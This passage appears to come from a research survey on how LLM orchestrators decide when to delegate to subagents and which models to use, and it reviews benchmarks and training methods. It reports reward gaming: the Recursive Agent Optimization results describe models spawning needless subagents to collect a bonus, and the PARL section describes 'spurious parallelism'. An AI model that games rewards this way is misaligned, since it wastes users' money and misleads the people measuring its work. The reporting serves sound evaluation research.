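Errors that passed from one agent to another account for more than half of the 124 lost tasks, including 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 and 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22. In a task about teaching assistants' workloads, GPT-5.6 Sol's data analyst stopped after a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary detail. The subagents that built the spreadsheet, notes and email relied on the summary without checking it. The run failed after 41 critical steps, while the single agent had solved the task in 21.

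In another 124 cases, unnecessary delegation used extra resources without changing the result. Agents could also schedule delegation poorly. In a task that required a spreadsheet, slides and an online sheet about course enrolment, GLM-5.3 had subagents read the course data in parallel, then used three more to write the files. It finished in 23 critical steps, 13 fewer than when working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol started four subagents on the same task but ran them one after another, taking 63 steps, compared with 25 when working alone. Both models chose correctly according to the task's yes-or-no label, which is "need".

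### Is the expert plan the best plan?

In the oracle runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the plan and mostly followed it, so these runs test the plans themselves. It succeeded about as often as the single agent (a utility of 49.6%) and needed about 13% fewer critical steps, but its cost utility of 23.6% means it cost about 3.2 times as much (0.764 / 0.236).

This is a reasonable trade for a user in a hurry, and it is consistent with the principles behind the plans, which are to work in parallel and keep the context clean, regardless of cost. But it is hard to call such a plan "golden", as Ding and colleagues do. The plan triples the cost and leaves success unchanged, so following it would be over-delegation for any user who cares about money and doesn't value the time saved. For that user, an orchestrator that ignored the plan and worked alone would have made the better decision, but its choice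 would count as under-delegation on the benchmark.

The evidence against the plans is limited too, because it comes from one fairly small model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same division of work. The plan may also have been clearly worth the money on some tasks, which the average would not show.

The no-need labels have had even less testing. With the oracle prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on only one of the 77 no-need tasks, so the runs don't show what dividing the other 76 well would have achieved. The other prompts led to delegation on no-need tasks, but the utilities combine the no-need and need tasks.

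The labels are also the same for every model, but whether a task needs subagents depends partly on how well the model handles a long context, as Anchan and Sen's theory predicts, and on how well it briefs and checks its subagents. The plan for one task, writing a survey of papers, uses parallel readers and writers. MiniMax-M3 used no subagents, checked some of its own work and finished in 48 steps, although its single-agent run had failed at the 100-step limit. The success may be luck, but it shows that the task didn't strictly need delegation.

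At least one task description also partly reveals whether to delegate. The student's survey task includes the statement "this is a multi-agent task" and requires a single subagent to write each file. An orchestrator that works alone on this task has ignored an instruction rather than misjudged whether delegation would help.

### Why Kimi-K3 ranks fourth

Kimi-K3 is the only model that did better than its single-agent baseline on success, steps and cost, yet three models rank above it on the MSQ index. On the 57 tasks it delegated, it took only 1% fewer steps and cost only 4% less. Over all 166 tasks, it solved 17 more tasks than the baseline and cost $0.40 less per task. Eleven of the extra successes came from tasks it delegated. Delegation can't explain the other six, which came from tasks it did alone.

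Kimi-K3 ranks low because the score multiplies average utility by F₁. Its average utility was the highest, at 52.6%, compared with 48.0% for GLM-5.3. Its hit precision was also the highest, at 52.7%, so its delegations fitted the plans better than any other model's. But it delegated only 25.2% of the planned units, which reduced its F₁ to 34.1%. If the score used hit precision instead of F₁, Kimi-K3 would come first with 27.7%, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 22.3%.

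Ding and colleagues multiply by F₁ so that an orchestrator gets full credit for good results only if they came from appropriate delegation. This makes sense if the plans are right, but if they are wrong, the index lowers the score of a model that correctly declined to follow them. A model that correctly worked alone on every task would have no matches, so its MSQ could not rise above zero.

### The case for labels

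Despite these problems, labels have a large practical advantage, because a tester can judge a decision without waiting for a noisy outcome. By the earlier estimate, testing one delegation decision on ProgramBench with paired runs would cost around $800. With labels, a tester can see from each run whether the agent delegated, and experts write the plans only once for all models.

The sampling error is also modest, with a standard error of about six percentage points for an over-delegation rate near 50% on 77 no-need tasks. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's 29.8% is therefore much larger than chance would plausibly explain, even with one run per task. Some of the 77 labels are probably wrong, but only a very unusual pattern of errors would reverse the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol delegates much more readily with this prompt.

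A label can also reflect what the orchestrator could know at the time. If three subagents read the thirty contracts and one fails because a server goes down, the paired result counts against delegating. An expert judging by what the orchestrator knew would still call the decision sensible, so outcome data can't replace judgment when evaluating a single run.

### What a better label would require

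Each label should specify the objective it assumes. For each task, a benchmark could publish how much a user would have to value success relative to money for delegation to be the right choice, and how much value the benchmark assigns to finishing sooner. Tasks where delegating and not delegating work about equally well should have a third label, "either", so that an agent isn't penalized for a choice that hardly matters.

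The plans also need a check on reliability. Ding and colleagues don't report how often independent annotators would agree on which tasks need subagents. *DelegationBench* had three annotators for its 156 scenarios and published their labels, so readers can see where the annotators disagreed. A delegation benchmark could also use several annotators and publish their labels, and it could accept every plan without a serious defect, as *Agent Planning Benchmark* does.

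Labeling each subagent's work separately would help with runs that are partly good. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026), a paper on training research agents, grades each subagent's report on its relevance and the quality of its evidence, whether or not the team succeeded. A useful report can appear in a failed run, and a good orchestrator can correct a misleading report. Publishing separate scores would also be better than multiplying them into one index. *DecisionBench* (May 2026), a benchmark of delegation between different models, reports quality, cost, delay and delegation rate separately.

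Most importantly, the labels should predict outcomes. A tester could run each model on all 166 tasks with delegation forbidden and again with delegation required, then check whether subagents help more on tasks labeled "need" than on those labeled "no-need." With one run of each task per condition, the benefit from subagents could differ between the two groups by up to about 20 percentage points by chance. Five runs per condition would reduce that to about 9 points and take 1,660 runs per model. The tester should also keep the prompt neutral or repeat the test with several prompts, since changing only the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's needless delegations from 7 to 44.

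## Does running subagents in parallel save time?

An orchestrator can delegate the right tasks and still save no time if it runs its subagents one after another, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on one task in MS-Eval. Starting them all at once doesn't guarantee a saving either, because the finishing time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The number of subagents running is a poor guide to the length of that path.

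### The critical path

Suppose an agent reads the thirty contracts in six batches of five, and each batch takes ten minutes. Working alone, it needs an hour. If no batch depends on another, six subagents can finish in ten minutes.

Now suppose two of the batches amend contracts in two of the others, so the subagents reading the amendments have to wait for the results from the original contracts. The critical path is then two batches long, and the work takes at least 20 minutes however many subagents run. Running three at a time is enough to finish in 20 minutes, because the two batches that have to wait can run in the second round.

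Finally, suppose the orchestrator needs another ten minutes to combine the results. The work now takes 30 minutes. A single agent that fills in one table as it reads doesn't need this step, so delegation only halves the time. The table compares these cases with one in which the orchestrator needlessly has two subagents read every batch:

| | Six independent batches | Same, but each read twice | Two batches must wait | Two wait, then combining |
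|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing time | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Total work | 60 min | 120 min | 60 min | 70 min |
| Average number of subagents running | 6 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Total work divided by finishing time | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Speed-up over one agent (60 min) | 6 times | 6 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Reading everything twice doubles both the number of subagents running and the ratio of total work to finishing time, but it saves no time. *From Delegation to Coordination* measures this ratio in steps, calls it "idealized speedup", and warns that redundant subagents can inflate it. Only the last row compares the run with what a single agent would have needed.

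*LAMaS* (2026), a platform for training faster multi-agent systems, is based on the observation that every model call adds to the cost, while delay depends on the critical path, the slowest chain of dependent calls. A needless subagent that finishes before the slowest one therefore adds cost but no delay.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to run subagents

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide when to work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report Moonshot's Kimi Team published in February, calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely.

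Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool result. The Kimi Team froze the subagents because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all did badly. Training both at once would make it unclear whom to reward. The reward has three parts:

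$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here r_perf scores the final result. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which guards against "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether parallel work would have gone better. r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, which guards against "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator collects the reward for parallel work by spawning many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that only the final result is rewarded by the end. Moonshot had not disclosed the exact schedule by May 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

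The Kimi Team also limited each attempt by its critical steps instead of its total steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 20, 25 and 40 steps, and one more step to answer, the run has 42 critical steps and 87 steps in total. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 30 steps raises the total to 117 but leaves the critical steps at 42. If the original run instead split the 40-step subtask evenly between two subagents, it would have 27 critical steps.

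Critical steps are only a rough measure of elapsed time, because a two-second search and a ten-minute test run each count as one step. The formula also assumes that the orchestrator waits for the whole group of subagents, even if the next subtask needs only one subagent's result.

### How much time Kimi K2.5 saved

The clearest saving is on WideSearch, where an agent fills in a large table with facts from many web pages. The Kimi Team measured how long each setup took to reach a given score, as a multiple of a common baseline. To reach 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 times the baseline, and the orchestrator with subagents took about 0.6 times. To reach 70%, the single agent took more than 7 times the baseline, and the orchestrator took about 1.6 times. Subagents cut the time by a factor of 3 to 4.5, with the largest saving at the highest target.

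It isn't entirely clear what "time" means here. The technical report gives the factor of 3 to 4.5 as a reduction in execution time, but Kimi's announcement of the model describes it as a reduction in critical steps, which translates into "up to" 4.5 times less wall-clock time.

Final scores also rose:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
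| Moonshot's in-house tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, most of this gain doesn't require subagents. A single agent that discarded its history whenever its context grew too long scored 74.9%, 3.5 points lower. But it needed many more critical steps, so the advantage of subagents was mainly speed. The in-house tasks, such as reading over 100 documents or downloading large sets of files, were designed to favour parallel work.

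The setups with subagents could also do far more work in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100. Like the coding comparisons at equal time, these results apply to a user who wants a quick answer and will pay for the extra work.

Moonshot has since raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6. The higher limit helps only on tasks with more than 100 independent parts. On the everyday tasks that Yuan and colleagues tested, going from four agents to six lowered the score.

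### SwarmBench: more subagents, less time saved

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, 50 of each of eight types. The benchmark, from August, groups them by the skill they mainly require:

| Skill | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Hard maths problems; downloading the right files from a simulated website; answering questions about many documents |
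| Choosing and briefing subagents | Reviewing a research paper; finding the cause of a software failure; a treasure hunt |
| Combining results | Writing a long survey; filling in a table from web searches |

In the treasure hunt, the orchestrator stays at a base and sends out scouts, which find keys and open chests, and carriers, which bring the chests back. Only delivered chests count. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, recovered about 10% of the total value.

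Gao and colleagues hide part of the task from the orchestrator and don't let it use the task's tools or answer by itself, so it has to rely on subagents, which run on six smaller models. As with Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator, this tests how well it organises subagents but not how well it decides whether to delegate.

Gao and colleagues measure parallel work in two ways:

$$\text{Rate} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,\Delta t_k}{\sum_k \Delta t_k} \qquad \text{Gain} = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

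The third and fourth rows of the contracts table are the parallelism rate and the parallelism gain. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running, where n_k is the number running during a period of length Δt_k. The average covers only periods with at least one subagent running, so it leaves out time the orchestrator spends combining results after the subagents finish. The parallelism gain is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the run's wall-clock time.

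Kimi-k2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini-3-flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained at least as much as Kimi-k2.5 with slightly fewer subagents running. Gao and colleagues conclude that saving time depends on avoiding idle waiting and repeated work, not on how many subagents run at once. The gain only partly measures this, because repeated work also raises the gain when run in parallel.

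A high gain doesn't imply high accuracy either. Gemini-3-flash ranked sixth of the ten orchestrators in average accuracy, at 38.6%. GPT-5.4 ranked first at 50.5%, and Kimi-k2.5 ranked ninth at 32.8%.

Kimi-k2.5 scored 12.1% on the web-search tables, although Moonshot had reported 79.0% on the same measure for WideSearch, the benchmark from which Gao and colleagues took these tasks. The SwarmBench version is harder, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7%. But Kimi-k2.5 had also learned to direct copies of itself while using its own tools, and it could do neither here. Its training may not carry over well to weaker subagents from other companies.

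AOrchestra, the system from Ruan and colleagues, starts subagents one at a time, so comparing it with the parallel system gives a rough idea of what running in parallel adds. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator in both systems, AOrchestra scored about the same on web-search tables (38.6% versus 38.7%) and slightly higher on software failures (10.7% versus 10.0%), but lower on the survey and the document questions. Although the systems differ in other ways too, parallel work probably affected speed more than accuracy on the first two types of task.

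### Scoring the orchestrator's work

SwarmBench also has a language model read the record of each run and score the orchestrator from 0 to 100 on dividing the work, delegating it and combining the results. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the final answer was right. For delegation, it should reward specific roles that don't overlap, bounded subtasks, and a number of subagents that suits the task. It should mark down an orchestrator that accepts one subagent's report despite conflicting evidence.

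Scores for combining results were consistently the lowest. To check the judge, Gao and colleagues had a person score 50 runs of each type of task:

| Skill | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Delegating it | 0.770 | 0.684 |
| Combining results | 0.726 | 0.739 |

The judge is therefore useful for ranking many runs but too imprecise to rely on for a single run. There was only one human annotator, so it is also unclear how much two people would have agreed.

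The correlations don't confirm that combining results is the weakest skill. If the judge took 20 points off every score for combining results, the correlation with the human scores would stay the same. Gao and colleagues would also need to compare the average human scores for the three skills.

Gao and colleagues then tried to improve the orchestrators without training them. Their method, SwarmExp, uses a language model to extract three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, short practical tips, and descriptions of what each subagent model does well or badly. The orchestrator gets these notes in its context on later tasks. With GPT-5.4, scores rose by 6.4 points on software failures, 6.5 on surveys and 2.9 on web-search tables. The gain on document questions was only 0.3 points, well below the standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points between repeated runs in the settings they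 checked.

Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 comparisons. The notes carried over less well between types of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1% on web-search tables without notes and 23.6% with notes from the same type of task, but only 11.4% with notes from the document questions. An orchestrator can evidently learn a way of dividing work that suits one type of task but hurts its performance on another.

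### SearchSwarm: learning from successful runs

In *SearchSwarm* (June 2026), Lan, Chen and colleagues tried to teach delegation by example. They gave a model research questions from two public datasets and a prompt that strongly encouraged it to delegate. The prompt told the orchestrator to explain to each subagent why its subtask mattered, what the team already knew and which leads had failed. Subagents had to cite a source for each important conclusion.

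Lan and colleagues kept only the orchestrator runs that ended in a correct answer, then removed runs with faults such as repeated identical calls or invented citations. In part of the data, a strong orchestrator directed weaker subagents, so that it had to check their work more carefully. They used the remaining runs to train Tongyi DeepResearch, a small open model built for web research:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
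|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4% | 68.1% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| GAIA | 70.9% | 82.5% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0% | 80.8% |

Before training, the model never started a subagent, even with the same prompt and tool. Afterwards, delegation made up more than 70% of the orchestrator's tool calls on BrowseComp and 43% to 51% on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch.

Delegation may not have produced the whole gain. When Lan and colleagues removed the subagent tool, the trained model still scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for the original. About a third of the improvement may therefore come from the model becoming better at research in general. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context by simpler rules, had also reached 67.9% on BrowseComp.

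Lan and colleagues describe the selected runs as containing correct delegation decisions, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the orchestrator delegated well. A run with a correct answer would pass the filter even if the orchestrator had started five subagents for a question it could have answered alone. The trained model used fewer subagents on GAIA, where correct answers most often took two or three calls, than on BrowseComp, where they took three to five. This difference may reflect judgment, or only how soon the orchestrator found the answer.

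### Do rewards for parallelism teach judgment or a habit?

An orchestrator with good judgment would spawn fewer subagents when they don't help. During Kimi K2.5's training, accuracy and the number of subagents running rose together, but this doesn't show that the model was learning when to use them. The Kimi Team rewarded it for spawning subagents and built the training tasks so that a single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit. On such tasks, an orchestrator that always split the work would do just as well as one that chose carefully.

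Phasing out the bonus removes the incentive to spawn subagents needlessly but doesn't discourage it. The limit on critical steps counts only the slowest subagent in each group, so adding faster ones doesn't raise the count. The final reward doesn't penalize token use or spending either.

In one example from the technical report, the user asked K2.5 to turn 32 videos of a game, 24 hours in all, into a web page. K2.5 sensibly started one subagent per video, although an instruction file had told it to use subagents for large videos. Later it started nine more to cut out short clips. One of their briefs contained the complete command for cutting a ten-second clip, so the orchestrator could have run the command itself.

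Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, provide more direct evidence that a reward can create such a habit. They trained models to delegate to copies of themselves. When the bonus depended on the number of subagents that succeeded, the model learned to start many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this by paying for the share that succeeded:

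$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here s is the agent's own success, from 0 to 1, and s_i is the success of its i-th subagent. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds gets a reward of 1.4 whether it has one successful subagent or ten. The formula removes the reason to add more subagents, but it still rewards delegating one trivial subtask, because an agent that succeeds alone gets only 1. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus mainly for models that delegate too little at the start, and they set λ to zero in their crafting-game experiments, where the model already delegated. Their trained agents finished up to 2.5 times faster than single agents when the subtasks could run in parallel.

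Rewarding speed doesn't always lead to waste. *ThreadWeaver* (December 2025), a related project, trained a model to split its reasoning into parallel branches and reports no clear sign of redundant ones. Its developers attribute this partly to a small, capped bonus for speed and a limit of 40,000 tokens across all branches. Every extra branch uses up some of that limit, whereas an extra branch can add nothing to PARL's count of critical steps.

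*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) penalises delay only in steps on the critical path, the sequence that determines the total running time. It also sets a minimum accuracy so that the system can't become faster simply by doing worse. A penalty on delay still doesn't discourage needless subagents that finish early enough not to delay the result.

*From Delegation to Coordination* shows that training can shorten the critical path without any reward for parallelism or speed. Its orchestrator earns a reward only for a correct final answer. The grades for subagents' reports only affect how much of the team's reward or penalty each subagent receives. Compared with giving every subagent the team's reward, this method raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 2.5 points and reduced critical steps by 24.5%. The orchestrator may have repeated fewer searches because the reports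 were more reliable. But the experiment didn't compare training with and without a bonus for parallelism, so it can't show how such a bonus affects judgment.

To tell whether a trained orchestrator delegates out of judgment or habit, a tester would have to give it tasks that it does better alone and let it choose whether to delegate. MS-Eval comes closest to this test, though its labels are uncertain. On MS-Eval, Kimi-K3, a later Moonshot model, rarely delegated when the experts advised against it, so it had no general habit of spawning subagents. However, delegating saved it almost no steps.

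## Do agents choose the right model for each subagent?

Once an orchestrator has decided what to delegate, it may also have to choose which model each subagent runs on. Sometimes only one model can do the work, as when a subtask involves images or audio, but usually several could do it at different prices. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) reports that prices per token differ by more than a factor of ten. A cheaper model saves money only if its errors, retries and checking cost less than the difference in price.

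### When a cheaper model saves money

Suppose a strong subagent would do a piece of work correctly at a cost of c_s. A cheaper one is worth using if

$$c_w + v + p\,\big[(1-m)\,r + m\,D\big] < c_s$$

Here c_w is the cost of running the cheaper subagent and v is the cost of checking its result. The cheaper subagent makes a mistake with probability p, and the check misses a share m of these mistakes. Redoing the work after a caught mistake costs r, and a missed mistake costs the user D.

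Suppose that for a batch of ten contracts, the strong subagent costs $1.00, the cheaper one $0.10, the check $0.20, and redoing the batch $1.00. If the cheaper subagent gets one batch in five wrong and the check catches every mistake, the expected cost is $0.10 + $0.20 + 0.2 × $1.00 = $0.50, half the price of the strong one. If the check misses one mistake in five, and each missed mistake costs the user $20, the expected cost rises to $1.26, making the strong subagent the better choice.

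Cheaper models therefore suit work that is much easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a renewal date in seconds if the report gives the page number, but checking a large code change can take as long as writing it. The cost of a run also depends on how many tokens the subagent uses. In Lyu and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.6 Luna cost a twentieth as much per token as Sol, yet adding Luna subagents made the run cost more than using a single Sol agent.

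### From routers to orchestrators

Researchers built systems that choose between models automatically before orchestrators began making that choice themselves. FrugalGPT (2023) asks a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if the answer looks unreliable. RouteLLM (2024) trains a separate program, called a router, to pick one model for each query, using data about which answers people prefer.

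Unlike a router, which chooses a model for a whole query that someone else wrote, an orchestrator chooses a model partway through a task, for a subtask it defined. It can also do the subtask itself. The best model for the subtask depends on how clear the brief is and how carefully the orchestrator will check the subagent's report. *Uno-Orchestra* trains one model both to divide the task and to assign each part to a model within a cost budget.

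The harness may also choose the model. Claude Code has a built-in subagent called Explore, which searches files and code without changing them. Anthropic states that Explore always ran on Haiku, its cheapest model line, until version 2.1.198. Since then it has used the same model as the main conversation, capped at Opus on Anthropic's own service. Delegating the same search can therefore cost more after the update, although the orchestrator's judgment hasn't changed.

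### How DecisionBench tests the choice

*DecisionBench*, from May 2026, tested 11 models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model served as the orchestrator and could choose helpers, or "peers", from the other ten.

The tasks come from three benchmarks: 133 from GAIA, 132 customer service conversations from τ-bench, and 160 from BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns. Every orchestrator attempted all 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances.

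The orchestrator delegates with a tool called call_model, which it can use up to ten times per task. In each call, it names a peer, writes the subtask and sets a budget. The peer receives only the subtask text and its own standing instructions. A second tool, read_profile, returns a description of a peer's strengths and weaknesses.

The developers wrote three versions of each profile. The first collects claims from vendors and public leaderboards. The second gives statistics from a separate set of profiling tasks. The statistical profile of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, lists a pass rate of 82% on tasks that involve following a company's policy, and 55% on tasks with long inputs, at $1.96 per success. The third contains summaries that two language models wrote after reading the same profiling runs.

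To score a choice, fixed rules label the steps of each run with one of seven skills, such as retrieving information or calculating. The most common label before a call counts as the skill that the orchestrator needed. Delegation fidelity is the share of calls that went to the peer with the highest pass rate for that skill in the profiling tasks:

| What the orchestrator knew about its peers | Calls scored | First-choice fidelity |
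|---|---|---|
| Names only ("blind") | 339 | 14.2% |
| Public claims, preloaded in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured statistics, preloaded | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by language models, preloaded | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured statistics, only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

In the preloaded conditions, the orchestrator could also request the full profiles. On each benchmark, the average task-quality score stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the blind condition's, and none of the overall differences was statistically significant.

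### Did profiles improve the choices?

Choosing at random among ten peers would give a fidelity of about 10%, so the 7.5% for preloaded public claims is no better than chance. Even in the best condition, agents missed the top-ranked peer in seven out of ten calls.

The rise in fidelity from 14.2% to 29.5% may overstate the improvement in judgment, because the orchestrators also delegated much less when profiles were available only on request. They made about 48 correct choices out of 339 in the blind condition and 36 out of 122 with profiles on request. Fidelity rose even though there were fewer correct choices, because other choices fell further, from about 291 to 86. The profiles may have helped the orchestrators recognise calls that weren't worth making, which is also useful, but fidelity doesn't measure that.

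Whenever profiles were available, the prompt also included advice to delegate only if a peer was clearly better at the subtask and the gain justified the cost. The blind prompt had no such advice, so the advice may account for part of the change.

The developers recommend giving information about peers through a tool instead of preloading it. The fairest evidence for this comes from the two conditions with measured statistics, where fidelity was 29.5% on request (122 calls) and 20.8% when preloaded (250 calls). With this many calls, the difference could plausibly be due to chance, especially because a few orchestrators made many of them.

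Fidelity is also a rough measure of a good choice. Of the 832 calls scored in the four conditions with profiles, 688 had the same skill label, "tool-call schema adherence", which means calling a tool with the correct name and arguments. This is the default label for any tool call that the rules don't classify as retrieval or calculation. An orchestrator could send a difficult reasoning problem to the best reasoner and still be scored as wrong because its earlier steps were ordinary tool calls.

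The ranking of peers is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41 of 52 profiling tasks with this label, and the standard error of that pass rate is nearly six percentage points. The best peer for the whole task may also not be the best for one part of it.

Most importantly, fidelity doesn't account for price. By the inequality above, a peer that succeeds slightly less often at a tenth of the cost can be the better choice, but *DecisionBench* would count choosing it as a miss.

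### Why better choices didn't raise quality

The orchestrators rarely delegated, so the flat quality doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant. In the blind condition, they made 0.41 calls per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench. When they could request profiles, these rates fell to 0.19, 0.06 and nearly zero.

By a rough calculation, the success rate could have risen only slightly even if every extra correct choice had turned a failed task into a solved one. On GAIA, with 0.19 calls per task and a 15.3-point rise in fidelity, the gain would be at most 2.9 percentage points. The limit is 0.9 points on BFCL and almost nothing on τ-bench, and it averages about 1.3 points over all tasks. The experiment's margin of error was about ±1.6 points, so it could easily have missed even a gain of that size.

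One orchestrator, Gemini 3 Flash, did improve a lot. It solved 40.6% of the GAIA tasks in the blind condition and 57.1% with profiles on request, and its fidelity rose from 11% to 33%. But this was the largest gain among many comparisons, each based on a single run per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on GAIA in all four conditions with profiles.

*SwarmBench*, where the orchestrator picks a model for each subagent, provides better evidence that knowing the subagents' abilities can help. Gao and colleagues tested SwarmExp's notes from earlier runs by removing one kind at a time. Without the notes on models, GPT-5.4 scored 3.9 points lower on software failures, 3.1 on surveys, 2.3 on web-search tables and 0.7 on document questions. The average loss was 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for removing the workflows and 1.8 for removing the tips. The differences between these averages are small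 relative to the variation between runs, so they don't establish that the notes on models matter most.

### Do models favour their own relatives?

*DecisionBench* measures self-preference by comparing how often an orchestrator calls models from its own company with how often it would do so by chance:

$$\text{Self-preference} = \frac{\text{share of calls to the same company}}{(k-1)/(N-1)}$$

Here N is the number of models in the pool and k is the number from the orchestrator's company. OpenAI had two of the 11 models, so GPT-5.5 would call the other one, GPT-5.4, 10% of the time if it chose among its ten peers at random. About 19 of its 52 calls went to GPT-5.4, which is 3.65 times the chance rate. This ratio was about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 1 for the Claude models, and 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

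The counts behind these ratios need some caution. The self-preference analysis lists 594 calls each for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or 1,188 together, which is more than the 1,171 calls in the whole fidelity analysis. Both figures could be right, because the delegation rates imply about 3,300 calls in total, and the fidelity analysis may leave out calls made before the orchestrator had taken any step with a skill label. But the appendix doesn't reconcile the totals, and the identical counts for two different models could also be a copying error.

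A high ratio doesn't necessarily indicate bias either, because GPT-5.4 was much cheaper to run than GPT-5.5 and may have been a sensible choice for some subtasks.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported a more extreme pattern in an earlier experiment. Two orchestrators were given a mix of models and tools and told to keep costs low, but this instruction did little to stop each one from favouring particular models. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, sent 73% of cases to GPT-5, the strongest model available.

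### How much room for improvement is there?

*DecisionBench* also estimates a "counterfactual ceiling", meaning how well each orchestrator could have done with perfect delegation. For every task in the blind condition, the developers imagine that the orchestrator had handed the entire task to the best peer for its main skill, and that the peer had succeeded at its usual rate:

| Benchmark | Actual success | Ceiling | Gap |
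|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 points |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 points |

The estimate assumes that handing off a task doesn't lower a peer's success rate. If peers reached only 70% of their usual rate, the gaps would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

A larger problem is that handing over a whole task amounts to replacing the orchestrator. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 17% of the GAIA tasks, and its ceiling was 80% because stronger models were available. A user could get most of that gain by starting with a stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 93% of the GAIA tasks as the orchestrator, at about $0.06 per task, compared with an average of $0.21 across all orchestrators. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro for everything on GAIA would have beaten the average ceiling by about 25 points and cost less.

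The gap therefore includes both the benefit of good delegation and the benefit of a better main model. To separate them, a tester would compare the best mixture of models with the best single model, as discussed above for Bhatt and colleagues' measure. The ceiling could also be too low, because an orchestrator that sent each part of a task to a different specialist might do better than any single peer.

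### Teaching an orchestrator to choose

Su and colleagues responded to the lopsided choices by training an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Only runs that ended in a correct answer received a reward, which depended on the run's cost, its speed and how well it matched the user's preferences among the tools. The available models and their prices changed from one training example to the next, so the orchestrator couldn't succeed by learning to always pick the same model.

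On τ²-Bench, another customer service benchmark, the trained orchestrator called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and still scored higher than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. It cost about 30% as much as GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 37.1% to GPT-5's 35.1% and was 2.5 times as cost-efficient. The training covered the whole process of solving a task, so some of the gain may come from better use of ordinary tools such as web search.

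Training can shift an orchestrator towards the cheaper or the stronger model, depending on the benchmark. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained an orchestrator that could call either a weak, cheap model or a strong, expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and from 62% to 77% on GAIA. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, it fell from 55% to 32%. The orchestrator evidently learned which benchmarks needed the stronger model, but these averages don't show whether it could also tell easy subtasks from hard ones within a benchmark.

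### A strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents

Many users give every subagent a cheaper model in advance instead of letting the agent choose. Anthropic tested this approach on an internal benchmark of difficult search questions and reported the results in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (November 2025). Opus 4.5 alone scored 74.8%. As an orchestrator that could search only through subagents, it scored 87.0% with Haiku 4.5 subagents, 85.4% with Sonnet 4.5 and 92.3% with Opus 4.5.

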